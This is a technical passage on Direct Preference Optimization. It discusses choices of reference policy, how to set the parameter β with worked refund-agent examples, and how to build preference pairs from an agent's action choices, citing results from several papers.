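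However, the fit cannot recover the original policy, because the judges have filtered the chosen options. B is the chosen action in 80% of the refund pairs and A in 20%, so a perfectly fitted reference has odds of 4 for B over A, instead of the original 0.5. DPO then multiplies these odds by 16 to reach 64, which counts the judges' preference twice. The fitted reference also gives escalation a probability of zero. Double counting is most serious when the same few actions recur throughout the data. In chat data, most chosen answers appear only once, and a short fit probably teaches the model more about general style than about any one preference.

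If the original policy drew both options in each pair independently, a reference fitted to all the options, chosen and rejected, would match that policy better than one fitted only to the chosen options, but it would also imitate the worse options. Either fit requires an extra round of supervised training. Fitting only to the chosen options also raises their probabilities, which leaves them more room to fall during DPO.

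### When the reference favours the rejected option

A reference can disagree with many of the labels even when it comes from the right model. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan and colleagues measured this disagreement for three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs of chat answers scored by GPT-4. Even the best reference, which had already had preference training, gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one in about 45% of pairs.

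When the reference policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, DPO often leaves that order unchanged. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with a commonly used value of $\beta$. On held-out pairs, the implicit rewards ranked the chosen answer first 72% of the time. The trained policy gave the chosen answer the higher probability only 50% of the time, up from 44% before training. The penalised objective allows for such cases, so they are a fault only if it gives the reference policy's probabilities too much weight.

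Yuan and colleagues assume that they do, and propose a variant called HyPO, which replaces the reference's log-odds of chosen to rejected, $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The loss still uses the reference when it gives the chosen action the higher probability, but otherwise treats it as neutral. In the refund example, minimising this loss gives odds of about 14, compared with 8 for DPO and 16 without a reference. If the reference odds were 1:1000, HyPO would still give odds of about 9, so it can make a very rare action the usual one.

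When both methods started from the same model, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time. The HyPO paper's headline results are larger, but they also use a stronger reference and an extra margin in the loss, without which the average gain over DPO falls by about half. The paper also warns that HyPO may amplify labelling errors, since a reference that disagrees with a label is sometimes right.

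Another response is to look for a better reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan tried two stronger models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to about 800 instructions with GPT-4's own. The scores are win rates in per cent, adjusted for answer length, at the best $\beta$ for each combination:

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
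|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Mistral did not do best with the strongest reference, and training Tulu with the Mistral reference made it worse than before training. Each model did best with a reference from its own family (Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2), and the authors suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained. Mistral's gain may come only from copying a better model, since its score of 20.3 is no higher than the 20.6 that its reference scores by itself.

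With a separate reference, the log-ratios no longer start at zero, so the check that the first loss should be 0.693 no longer applies. For example, a reference with odds of 2:1 for B over A would give the untrained refund agent a margin of −0.693, and the target odds after training would be 32:1.

### Refreshing the reference

Instead of finding a better model, a developer can use the policy's own progress. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, call this trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) and test two versions. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ training steps. A soft update moves the reference's parameters part of the way towards the policy's after every step:

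$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Each refresh of the reference changes which policy minimises the loss. Suppose we train the refund agent to the minimum, copy it into the reference and train it again on the same pairs. Over three rounds, its odds of B to A go from 0.5 to 8, 128 and 2,048. Each round multiplies the odds by 16, even though the judges still agree only 80% of the time. For a tabular policy, $k$ complete rounds give the same result as one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$.

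In a neural network, the quality of the result also depends on how training reaches a given distance from the starting model. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at several values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 150 provocative prompts. At large distances from the starting model, TR-DPO's answers were better than ordinary DPO's at the same distance, and lowering $\beta$ did not give DPO the same quality. Gorbatovski and colleagues explain that the loss flattens as margins grow, which makes it hard to reverse an early fall in the probability of the chosen options. Replacing the reference policy with the current policy returns the margins to zero and restores the slope of the loss.

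The largest gain came with Llama 3. Starting from a supervised version of the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 18.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3% for soft updates and 27.7% for hard ones. The DPO score comes from the *SimPO* paper, not a new run, so some of the difference may come from the set-up. Results for summarisation with the Pythia models were mixed. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, hard updates beat DPO in 49% of comparisons and lost in 41%, while soft updates won 40% and lost 48%. With the 12-billion-parameter model, both versions lost slightly more often than they won.

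Refreshing the reference also removes most of the benefit of storing its log-probabilities. Soft updates require keeping both models in memory throughout training and running the reference on every batch. With hard updates, the program can compute the reference's log-probabilities once per refresh, which is practical if refreshes are rare.

Developers who repeat preference training over many rounds often refresh the reference and also collect new pairs from the latest policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study where this leads. Their reference in round $t$ is a weighted geometric mean of the current policy and a fixed original:

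$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\,\alpha}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\alpha}$$

The reference stays fixed if $\alpha = 0$ and follows the policy completely if $\alpha = 1$. In the refund example, $\alpha = 0.5$ makes the odds settle at 128, the same as a single run with $\beta = 0.25$. In general, the odds settle where they would with a fixed reference and $\beta(1-\alpha)$ in place of $\beta$, so nothing limits them at $\alpha = 1$.

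Chen and colleagues prove their main results for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO. When judges rank the options consistently and $\alpha = 1$, all the probability eventually goes to the top option. When preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy can keep cycling too. It is unstable at $\alpha = 1$ if any of the new pairs come from the current policy. Keeping part of the reference fixed, penalising change more strongly and mixing in older data all help it to settle. Using tables of probabilities rather than language models, they also ran the process on about 5,000 sets of preferences among four answers, built from human ratings, and saw both the collapse onto one answer and the cycling.

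### Successive stages with different objectives

A related practice is to train a model on one objective after another, such as harmlessness first and helpfulness second. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested this in both orders on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using four datasets, each split into two objectives. They trained adapters, small sets of added parameters, and left the base model unchanged.

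The training reference for each stage was the model at the start of that stage. The evaluation reference was always the original base model, so margins from different stages were comparable. In one run, the harmlessness margin was 0.925 after the first stage and 0.707 after the second. Measured against the second stage's own reference, the final margin would be −0.218, which would hide that the model still favoured harmless answers more than the base model did.

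| Dataset | Order of objectives | Margin on first objective after stage 1 | Margin on first objective after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmless, then helpful | 0.925 | 0.707 |
| HH-RLHF | helpful, then harmless | 0.731 | 0.228 |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless, then helpful | 14.071 | 16.930 |
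| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful, then harmless | 0.622 | 1.230 |

On HH-RLHF, the second stage undid between a quarter and two thirds of the first stage's effect, but on PKU-SafeRLHF it strengthened that effect. Using the first-stage model as the reference evidently did not protect what that stage had taught. The loss includes only the second stage's pairs, and the reference affects only how much weight each pair gets, so the loss has no term for the first stage's prompts. The gradients of the two objectives were nearly orthogonal, so Bhandari and colleagues doubted that direct conflict between the objectives was the main cause of the forgetting. They scored fixed pairs of answers without generating text, so their figures measure changes in relative probability, not in what the model would write.

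### Training without a reference

Deleting the reference terms from the loss is equivalent to using a reference that gives every option the same probability. Liu, Liu and Cohan prove that the corresponding objective is the expected reward plus $\beta$ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. This objective therefore pushes the policy towards randomness instead of towards its earlier behaviour.

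The right objective depends on what the labels mean. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) shows this with artificial data. When the preferences encode the difference between the reference and a target policy, using the log-ratio as the reward recovers the target. If the log-probability alone is the reward, the policy converges to the preference distribution itself. At $\beta = 1$, a reference-free refund agent choosing between A and B would look up the order 80% of the time, reproducing the judges' percentages. DPO would quadruple the odds, from 1:2 to 2:1, and the agent would look up the order 67% of the time. DPO is the better fit if the shop's staff meant "do this more often than you do now".

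For text, equal probability for every output is a poor starting point, because long outputs have much lower probabilities than short ones. When Liu, Liu and Cohan removed the reference and changed nothing else, their Mistral model scored 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2 at its best $\beta$, against 16.3% for DPO, and its answers were about twice as long. *SimPO* therefore divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, written $|a|$, and requires the chosen option to win by a target margin $\gamma$:

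$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|a_c|}\log\pi_\theta(a_c\mid s) - \frac{\beta}{|a_r|}\log\pi_\theta(a_r\mid s) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by between 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points in all four settings, which used supervised and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Without SimPO's division by length, the supervised Mistral model's score fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers.

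Yuan and colleagues later ran the methods again with a small search over settings for each. These are their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 22.6 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | 24.3 | 31.8 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
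| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 40.9 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

DPO has the lowest score in every row. However, its score here for the supervised Mistral model is 7.5 points higher than in the *SimPO* paper, and that gap is larger than the advantage the paper reports for SimPO. Differences in tuning and evaluation can therefore be as large as differences between methods. TR-DPO scores higher than SimPO on Llama but lower on Mistral, so the table does not show whether it is better to refresh the reference or drop it.

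Reference-free training still starts from the fine-tuned model, and a low learning rate keeps the policy fairly close to it. *SimPO* reports only a modest KL divergence after training, but warns that without an explicit penalty, a model could in principle reach a low loss while its outputs get worse.

Dividing by length can also cause trouble when the outputs are actions. Suppose that, in the same state, one command has three tokens with an average log-probability of −0.4, and another has a single token with a log-probability of −0.6. SimPO gives the longer command the higher score, but the agent issues it with probability 0.30 and the shorter one with probability 0.55. Commands should be compared by their total log-probability, because an agent acts on whole commands.

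The same reversal can happen between two commands in one state. If a three-token command has an average log-probability of −0.4 per token and a single-token command has −0.5, the three-token command has the higher average but the lower probability, 0.30 compared with 0.61.

### The reference in a decision task

For an agent that chooses actions, the natural reference is a behaviour-cloned policy. If the shop's staff almost never looked up orders, the clone starts near the 1:1000 row of the first table. At $\beta = 0.5$, comparisons alone will then make lookups the usual action only if about 97% of judges favour them. Adding demonstrations of lookups before cloning can help more. If they raise the reference odds to 1:9, the same 80% agreement gives final odds of 1.8.

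A rule-based controller that always takes the same action in a given state cannot serve as the reference unchanged, because the other actions would stay at zero probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves this for the options in the data. An engineer can give every permitted action a small probability, but if the reference gives B a 1% chance and A a 99% chance, the final odds of B against A are still only 0.16.

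When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or an amount of money, any exact value has probability zero, so the policy is described by a probability density. The loss keeps its form, but each log-ratio uses densities instead of probabilities. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* requires the reference density to be positive wherever the compared actions fall.

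Suppose the agent can offer a goodwill credit, and its clone chooses the amount from a normal distribution with a mean of £10 and a standard deviation of £2. Training adjusts only the mean, $\mu$. For a chosen amount $a_c$ and a rejected amount $a_r$, the difference between the log-ratios simplifies to

$$\frac{(a_c - a_r)(\mu - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}^2}$$

where $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the clone's mean and standard deviation. If 80% of judges prefer £12 to £8, this difference has to reach 2.773 at $\beta = 0.5$, which puts the new mean at £12.77. That is more than the amount the judges preferred, because the pairs show only that £12 is better than £8. Comparisons between £12 and £14 could correct it.

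The reference's standard deviation matters as much as its mean. With a standard deviation of £0.50, the same labels would move the policy's mean only to £10.17, because £8 and £12 would each be four standard deviations from the reference mean. Halving the standard deviation has the same effect on the policy's mean as quadrupling $\beta$. Many cloned controllers output a single best value with no spread, so anyone who adds a standard deviation in order to use DPO is also choosing how strongly the reference constrains the policy.

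## Setting the parameter β

Training starts from the reference policy, and $\beta$ determines how far the preferences move the policy from there. In the formula for the optimal policy, $\beta$ divides the rewards, but in the loss it multiplies the difference between the log-ratios, so its effects in the two places look opposite.

### Temperature and inverse temperature

The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so $\beta$ acts as a temperature, a number that divides scores before they go into an exponential. As $\beta$ rises, the policy approaches the reference, and as $\beta$ falls towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the action with the highest reward.

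Let $\Delta$ be the log-ratio of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. The loss contains $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, so $\beta$ acts as an inverse temperature. A higher $\beta$ makes the predicted preference more confident for the same change in the policy.

Both descriptions come from one equation, $r(s,a_c) - r(s,a_r) = \beta\Delta$. The labels determine the left side, which is 1.386 when 80% of judges prefer $a_c$. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller $\Delta$ gives the same product, so the policy ends closer to the reference. The sampling temperature for text generation is a separate quantity, and raising it moves the policy towards equal probabilities, not towards the reference.

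A low $\beta$ also slows training. The gradient contains a factor of $\beta$, so with plain gradient descent, the refund agent's first step at $\beta = 0.1$ changes the logits by a fifth as much as at $\beta = 0.5$. That change is multiplied by $\beta$ again in the margin, so the agent needs about 25 times as many steps to reach the same margin. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, remove part of this difference. A run with a low $\beta$ may still stop well before reaching the minimum, so its result would depend on the number of steps as well as on $\beta$.

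### The odds rule

If a share $p$ of the labels prefers one option, the loss reaches its minimum when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = p$. Solving for $\Delta$ and taking exponentials gives a rule for the odds of that option against the other:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{reference odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For the refund agent, with 80% of labels preferring a look-up (B) to an immediate refund (A), the rule gives these end points:

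| β | Multiplier | Final odds of B to A | Probability of B | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 0.9997 | 1.20 |

A low $\beta$ magnifies small majorities. At $\beta = 0.1$, 60% agreement multiplies the odds by 58. A low $\beta$ also magnifies sampling errors. If the true share is 80% and the shop collects 100 labels, the observed share will often fall between 76% and 84%. The multiplier then ranges from 3.2 to 5.3 at $\beta = 1$, but from about 100,000 to 16 million at $\beta = 0.1$.

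Lambert points out that the dataset and $\beta$ together determine the final KL divergence in DPO. Some reinforcement-learning systems instead adjust the KL penalty during training.

### When every label agrees

If all the labels favour B, $p/(1-p)$ is infinite. The loss then has no minimum, and training drives the probability of A towards zero whether $\beta$ is 0.1 or 100. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) make this their main objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The penalty restrains the policy less as the preferences approach unanimity.

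The labels for a pair of replies can be unanimous even when judges disagree. If 80% of judges favour reply B, three labels will all favour B about half the time. If a dataset has only one label per pair, it is unanimous on every pair.

Azar and colleagues tested this on three actions, with a uniform reference policy and one comparison for each pair of actions, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the top-ranked action at every value of $\beta$ they tried.

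They trace the problem to the scale on which DPO measures preferences. In their general formulation, a method maximises the average of some function of the probability that an option wins, minus the usual KL penalty. For DPO that function is the log-odds, which has no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the win probability itself, so both improvements count equally. The resulting loss is a squared error:

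$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

IPO gives $\Delta$ a finite target for each pair. At $\beta = 0.5$ the target is 1, so unanimous labels multiply the odds of the preferred response by $e$, or about 2.7, and the loss pulls a policy that overshoots back towards the target. When only a share $p$ of the labels agree, the minimum is at $\Delta = (2p-1)/(2\beta)$. With 80% agreement and $\beta = 0.5$, IPO would raise the refund agent's odds of B to A only from 0.5 to 0.91, while DPO would raise them to 8. IPO would need a $\beta$ of about 0.11 to match DPO, so a value tuned for one loss is wrong for the other.

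The two methods can also disagree about which action is best. In another of Azar and colleagues' examples, one action beats each of the other three 75% of the time. A second action loses to two of its rivals but beats the third 99% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO favours the first action, while DPO favours the second because it uses log-odds, which are much higher for a 99% win rate than for a 75% one.

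### Early stopping and label smoothing

A real training run ends long before the odds become infinite, and Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit the overfitting. They also suggest that two-stage RLHF overfits less because, in practice, the reward model underfits unanimous labels, so its scores stay finite.

In chat models, the danger seems milder than the theory implies. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's win rate on dialogue peaked fairly early in training and declined only slightly afterwards. Zephyr's developers reported that DPO overfitted their data without harming the 7-billion-parameter chat model, so they kept the final checkpoint. Liu and colleagues followed the same recipe at the same $\beta$ of 0.1 but chose the checkpoint by its loss on held-out pairs. Their model scored 14.0% on AlpacaEval 2, against 13.4% for Zephyr. With about 800 test prompts, the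 sampling error on such a score is roughly one percentage point, so this comparison shows no clear benefit from stopping early.

Label smoothing changes the loss itself. It assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong and gives the opposite label that much weight:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Lambert lists this variant as conservative DPO. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how a noise rate $\varepsilon$ splits the gradient into two parts. The part scaled by $1-\varepsilon$ gets more weight when the model ranks a pair wrongly, and the part scaled by $\varepsilon$ gets more weight when the model ranks it correctly. When the labels are unanimous, the two parts balance at a margin of $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this margin is 2.2, which multiplies the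 odds by 81 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 3.5 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. Smoothing therefore restores a finite minimum but does not replace a sensible $\beta$.

IPO has some support outside toy problems. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared several losses on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, and IPO did better than plain DPO. The comparison used one dataset and doesn't show that unanimous labels caused the difference.

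### Output length

The odds rule applies to whole outputs, and the log-probability of an output is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. At $\beta = 0.1$ and 80% agreement, $\Delta$ has to reach 13.9. That averages 2.3 per token for two three-token commands, a tenfold change in each token's probability, but only 0.023 per token for two 300-token replies, a change of about 2%. The same labels and $\beta$ can therefore greatly change an agent's choice between commands while barely changing the wording of a chat reply.

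Published values of $\beta$ differ by orders of magnitude. Rafailov and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 when training a model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. In *Agentic-DPO* (2026), Chen and Yuille train agents on single actions, such as tool calls, and set $\beta$ to 0.008. They then divide it by the square root of the token count of the longer action in each pair, so that long actions do not dominate short ones. When the longer action has 25 tokens, $\beta$ falls to 0.0016, and even a million-fold change in the odds would produce a margin of only 0.02. The preference loss then hardly limits how far the policy moves, and an added imitation loss has to keep it near the expert's actions.

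Another remedy is to divide each log-ratio by the length of its output, as *SimPO* does with log-probabilities. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses this form of DPO for eight open models, as the developers of the Tülu 3 models recommended. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also normalises by length, but over whole trajectories and because unequal lengths leave part of the partition function uncancelled in its derivation. The practical benefit for chat is uncertain. In *SimPO*'s experiments, adding length normalisation to DPO clearly helped only the supervised Mistral model, whose preference data had a strong length bias.

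Averaging the log-ratios over tokens instead of summing them makes the margin much smaller, so $\beta$ has to be larger. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies $\beta$ by a reference length taken from the training data. With a reference length of 200 tokens, a $\beta$ of 0.1 for summed log-ratios becomes 20 for averaged ones. The two losses are exactly equal only when both outputs have 200 tokens.

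$\beta$ also affects the length of the outputs. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports results on dialogue and summarisation with $\beta$ set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Lower values gave longer answers on average, and many were far longer than either the chosen or the rejected answers in the data.

### A controlled sweep

Liu and colleagues varied $\beta$ while holding the rest of the recipe fixed, using the same Mistral and Tulu 2 models as in their comparison of reference policies. The table gives each model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and how often it gave the chosen answer in a held-out pair the higher probability. All figures are in per cent:

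| β | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2: win rate | Tulu 2: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5 | 9.4 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3 | 10.0 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4 | 10.5 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5 | 7.9 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4 | degenerate text | 68.0 |

Both models performed best with β well below 0.1, the value that the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 had used. But the useful range ends abruptly. At 0.01, Tulu 2 was worse than before training, and at 0.005 it no longer produced usable text.

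Ranking accuracy rose for both models as $\beta$ fell, and Tulu 2 ranked the most pairs correctly at the setting where its text broke down. Choosing $\beta$ by ranking accuracy on held-out pairs would therefore have led to the worst setting for both models. A low $\beta$ lets the policy reverse more of the reference's rankings, but it also produces extreme changes in the probabilities of some tokens, which Liu and colleagues think makes the model unstable.

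### Adapting β during training

The best value of $\beta$ depends on the pairs as well as the model. Wu and colleagues compared the original Anthropic dialogues, in which the two replies are often of similar quality, with a version in which a small model had written the rejected replies. On the original pairs, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from 42% to 33%. On the version with the small model's replies, where the gap in quality was wide, a higher $\beta$ helped. They think a low value lets the model overfit such easy pairs.

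Their method sets a new $\beta$ for every batch:

$$\beta_{\mathrm{batch}} = \left[1 + \alpha\,(\bar{m} - m_0)\right]\beta_0$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the batch's average margin, $m_0$ is a running average of the margin over earlier batches, $\beta_0$ is usually 0.1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and a batch's average margin is 1 above the running average, $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 0.15. The method also samples 80% of each batch for training, favouring pairs whose margins are close to the average, because an extreme margin may indicate a wrong label or a pair from which the model has little left to learn.

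With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate rose from 51.5% for plain DPO to 55.2% with the changing $\beta$, and to 57.1% after adding the filter. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the changing $\beta$ alone added less than one percentage point, and most of the gain came only with the filter.

Setting $\beta$ separately for each pair worked badly because individual outliers pushed it to extremes. On a mixture with 40% wide-gap pairs, the per-pair method won 17% of comparisons, compared with 29% for plain DPO and 35% for the per-batch method. Wu and colleagues give only one plain DPO score for each mixture, so it is unclear how much of the per-batch gain a better fixed $\beta$ would have achieved.

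*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does adapt $\beta$ for each pair, but bases the adjustment on an estimate of how the policy would behave at slightly higher and lower values. The estimate uses a property of the optimal policy:

$$\log\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda} = \lambda\log\pi^*_\beta + (1-\lambda)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \text{constant}$$

Averaging the logits of the trained policy and the reference approximates the policy for a higher $\beta$. For the refund agent, an equal average of the logits of the reference and the policy trained at $\beta = 0.5$ gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, exactly the result of training at $\beta = 1$. For text, the equation holds only approximately when applied token by token, but it can still be used to preview a higher $\beta$ without another training run.

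### A tuning procedure

1. Check whether the training code sums or averages the token log-probabilities. If it averages them, multiply any $\beta$ published for summed log-probabilities by a typical output length.

2. If there are only a few distinct actions and many labels for each pair, calculate $\beta$ directly. To multiply the odds by $k$ when a share $p$ agrees, set $\beta = \log(p/(1-p))/\log k$. Suppose the shop wants the agent to look up the order four times as often as it refunds at once. The odds have to rise from 0.5 to 4, so $k = 8$, and 80% agreement gives a $\beta$ of 0.67.

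3. Otherwise, train at several values, each about half the one before. For chat replies with summed log-probabilities, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 are a reasonable first set. For short commands, start at 1. Keep the data, learning rate and number of steps the same, and save checkpoints along the way.

4. Generate outputs on held-out tasks from each checkpoint, and record task success, KL divergence from the reference and output length. Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence in their film-review experiment, which shows how much reward each run gained for a given distance from the reference. Length matters because an automated judge may favour long outputs. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

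5. Use the sampling temperature that the finished system will use. In Wu and colleagues' summarisation test, plain DPO's win rate fell to 25% at a temperature of 1, while their adaptive method still won 54% of comparisons.

6. Among the values whose scores are within sampling error of the best, choose the largest $\beta$, and repeat that run with another random seed. In Liu and colleagues' sweep, going one step above the best value cost at most half a percentage point, while going one step below it cost 2.6 points for Tulu 2 and 3.9 for Mistral.

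## Making preference pairs from action choices in a state

Unlike a judge comparing two finished chat replies, a judge comparing two actions has to choose while the task is still under way. The value of looking up an order, for example, depends on what the agent then does with the record. The judge's label therefore relies on an assumption about the rest of the task, and that assumption determines what the policy learns from DPO.

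### What the margin measures

With no discounting, the optimal Q-value is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, net of later penalties:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right]$$

Within one state, the agent faces the one-step problem that led to the DPO loss, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward. The solution has the same form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

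The optimal policy is thus proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{Q^*/\beta}$. As in the one-step case, the implicit reward of an action is its advantage, now $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. For two actions in the same state $V^*$ cancels, and the margin is

$$Q^*(s,a_c) - Q^*(s,a_r)$$

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive the equivalent result for a language model, with each token as an action. Their $Q^*$ includes the current step's reference term, which the definition here leaves out, but the policy is the same.

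DPO recovers this margin only if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with $Q^*$ as the score. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) prove for complete chains of reasoning that the margin at the minimum of the loss equals the gap in whatever score produced the labels. If that score is not $Q^*$, DPO fits the gap in that score instead.

Suppose 60% of the requests the refund agent receives are genuine, the right outcome earns 5 points and the wrong one earns none, and a look-up deducts 0.12 points. Refunding at once is right 60% of the time, so its Q-value is 3. After a look-up, the agent sees either a valid purchase or no record, and must refund or refuse. The cloned agent handles this second choice badly, refunding in 90% of cases whatever the record shows.

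With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy breaks the habit and almost always decides correctly, but it pays a penalty for the change. The two states are worth

$$0.5\log\left(0.9\,e^{10}+0.1\right) = 4.95 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5\log\left(0.1\,e^{10}+0.9\right) = 3.85$$

with and without a valid purchase. The Q-value of the look-up is therefore $0.6\times 4.95 + 0.4\times 3.85 - 0.12 = 4.39$, which is 1.39 more than the Q-value of an immediate refund. Bradley–Terry judges who foresaw all this would prefer the look-up in 80% of comparisons, the figure in the running example.

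### Labels that assume a different policy

Judges rarely know how an optimal agent would finish the task. The shop could instead let the cloned agent finish it after each action and score the results. After a look-up, the clone would reach the right outcome in $0.6\times 0.9 + 0.4\times 0.1 = 58\%$ of cases, so the look-up would be worth 2.78 points, less than the 3 points for refunding at once. Labels based on these values would favour the look-up only 45% of the time, and DPO would lower its odds from 0.5 to 0.32.

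The labels are accurate. For an agent that ignores what it finds, looking up the order is a waste of effort. But they measure $Q^\mu$, the Q-value when a policy $\mu$ finishes the task, and the best that DPO can then produce is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^\mu(s,a)/\beta}$$

*Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to train simulated robots from recorded data, and calls it a policy improvement step. If $\mu$ is also the reference and the Q-values are accurate, the new policy is at least as good as $\mu$ in every state. The new policy maximises the average of $Q^\mu$ minus a penalty for departing from $\mu$. Keeping $\mu$ unchanged would score $V^\mu(s)$ with no penalty, so the average $Q^\mu$ of the new policy's actions is at least $V^\mu(s)$. This guarantee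 covers one improvement step, and reaching the optimum may take several.

For the refund agent, the order of those improvements matters. Training it first to choose between refunding and refusing once the record is open removes the bad habit. If the shop then lets the improved agent finish each task, the look-up scores about 4.88 points against 3, and it is preferred in 87% of the labels. This is more than 80% because raw outcomes leave out the penalty for breaking the habit. Labelling the opening decision first would have made look-ups rarer, leaving the agent fewer cases from which to learn to read a record.

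### What makes a pair valid

Both actions must belong to the same state, or the $V^*$ terms do not cancel. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) makes the same point about prompts. Suppose a pair compares a correct refund on a valid purchase with a correct refusal when there is no record of a purchase. Both earn 5 points, so judges who look at outcomes would split evenly, and DPO would try to make the two implicit rewards equal. But the optimal implicit rewards are 0.05 for the refund and 1.15 for the refusal, because the clone tends to give refunds.

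For an agent built on a language model, the state is everything in its context: the instructions, the history and the latest observation. Two attempts that reach the same web page by different routes are in different states, unless the prompt leaves out the route.

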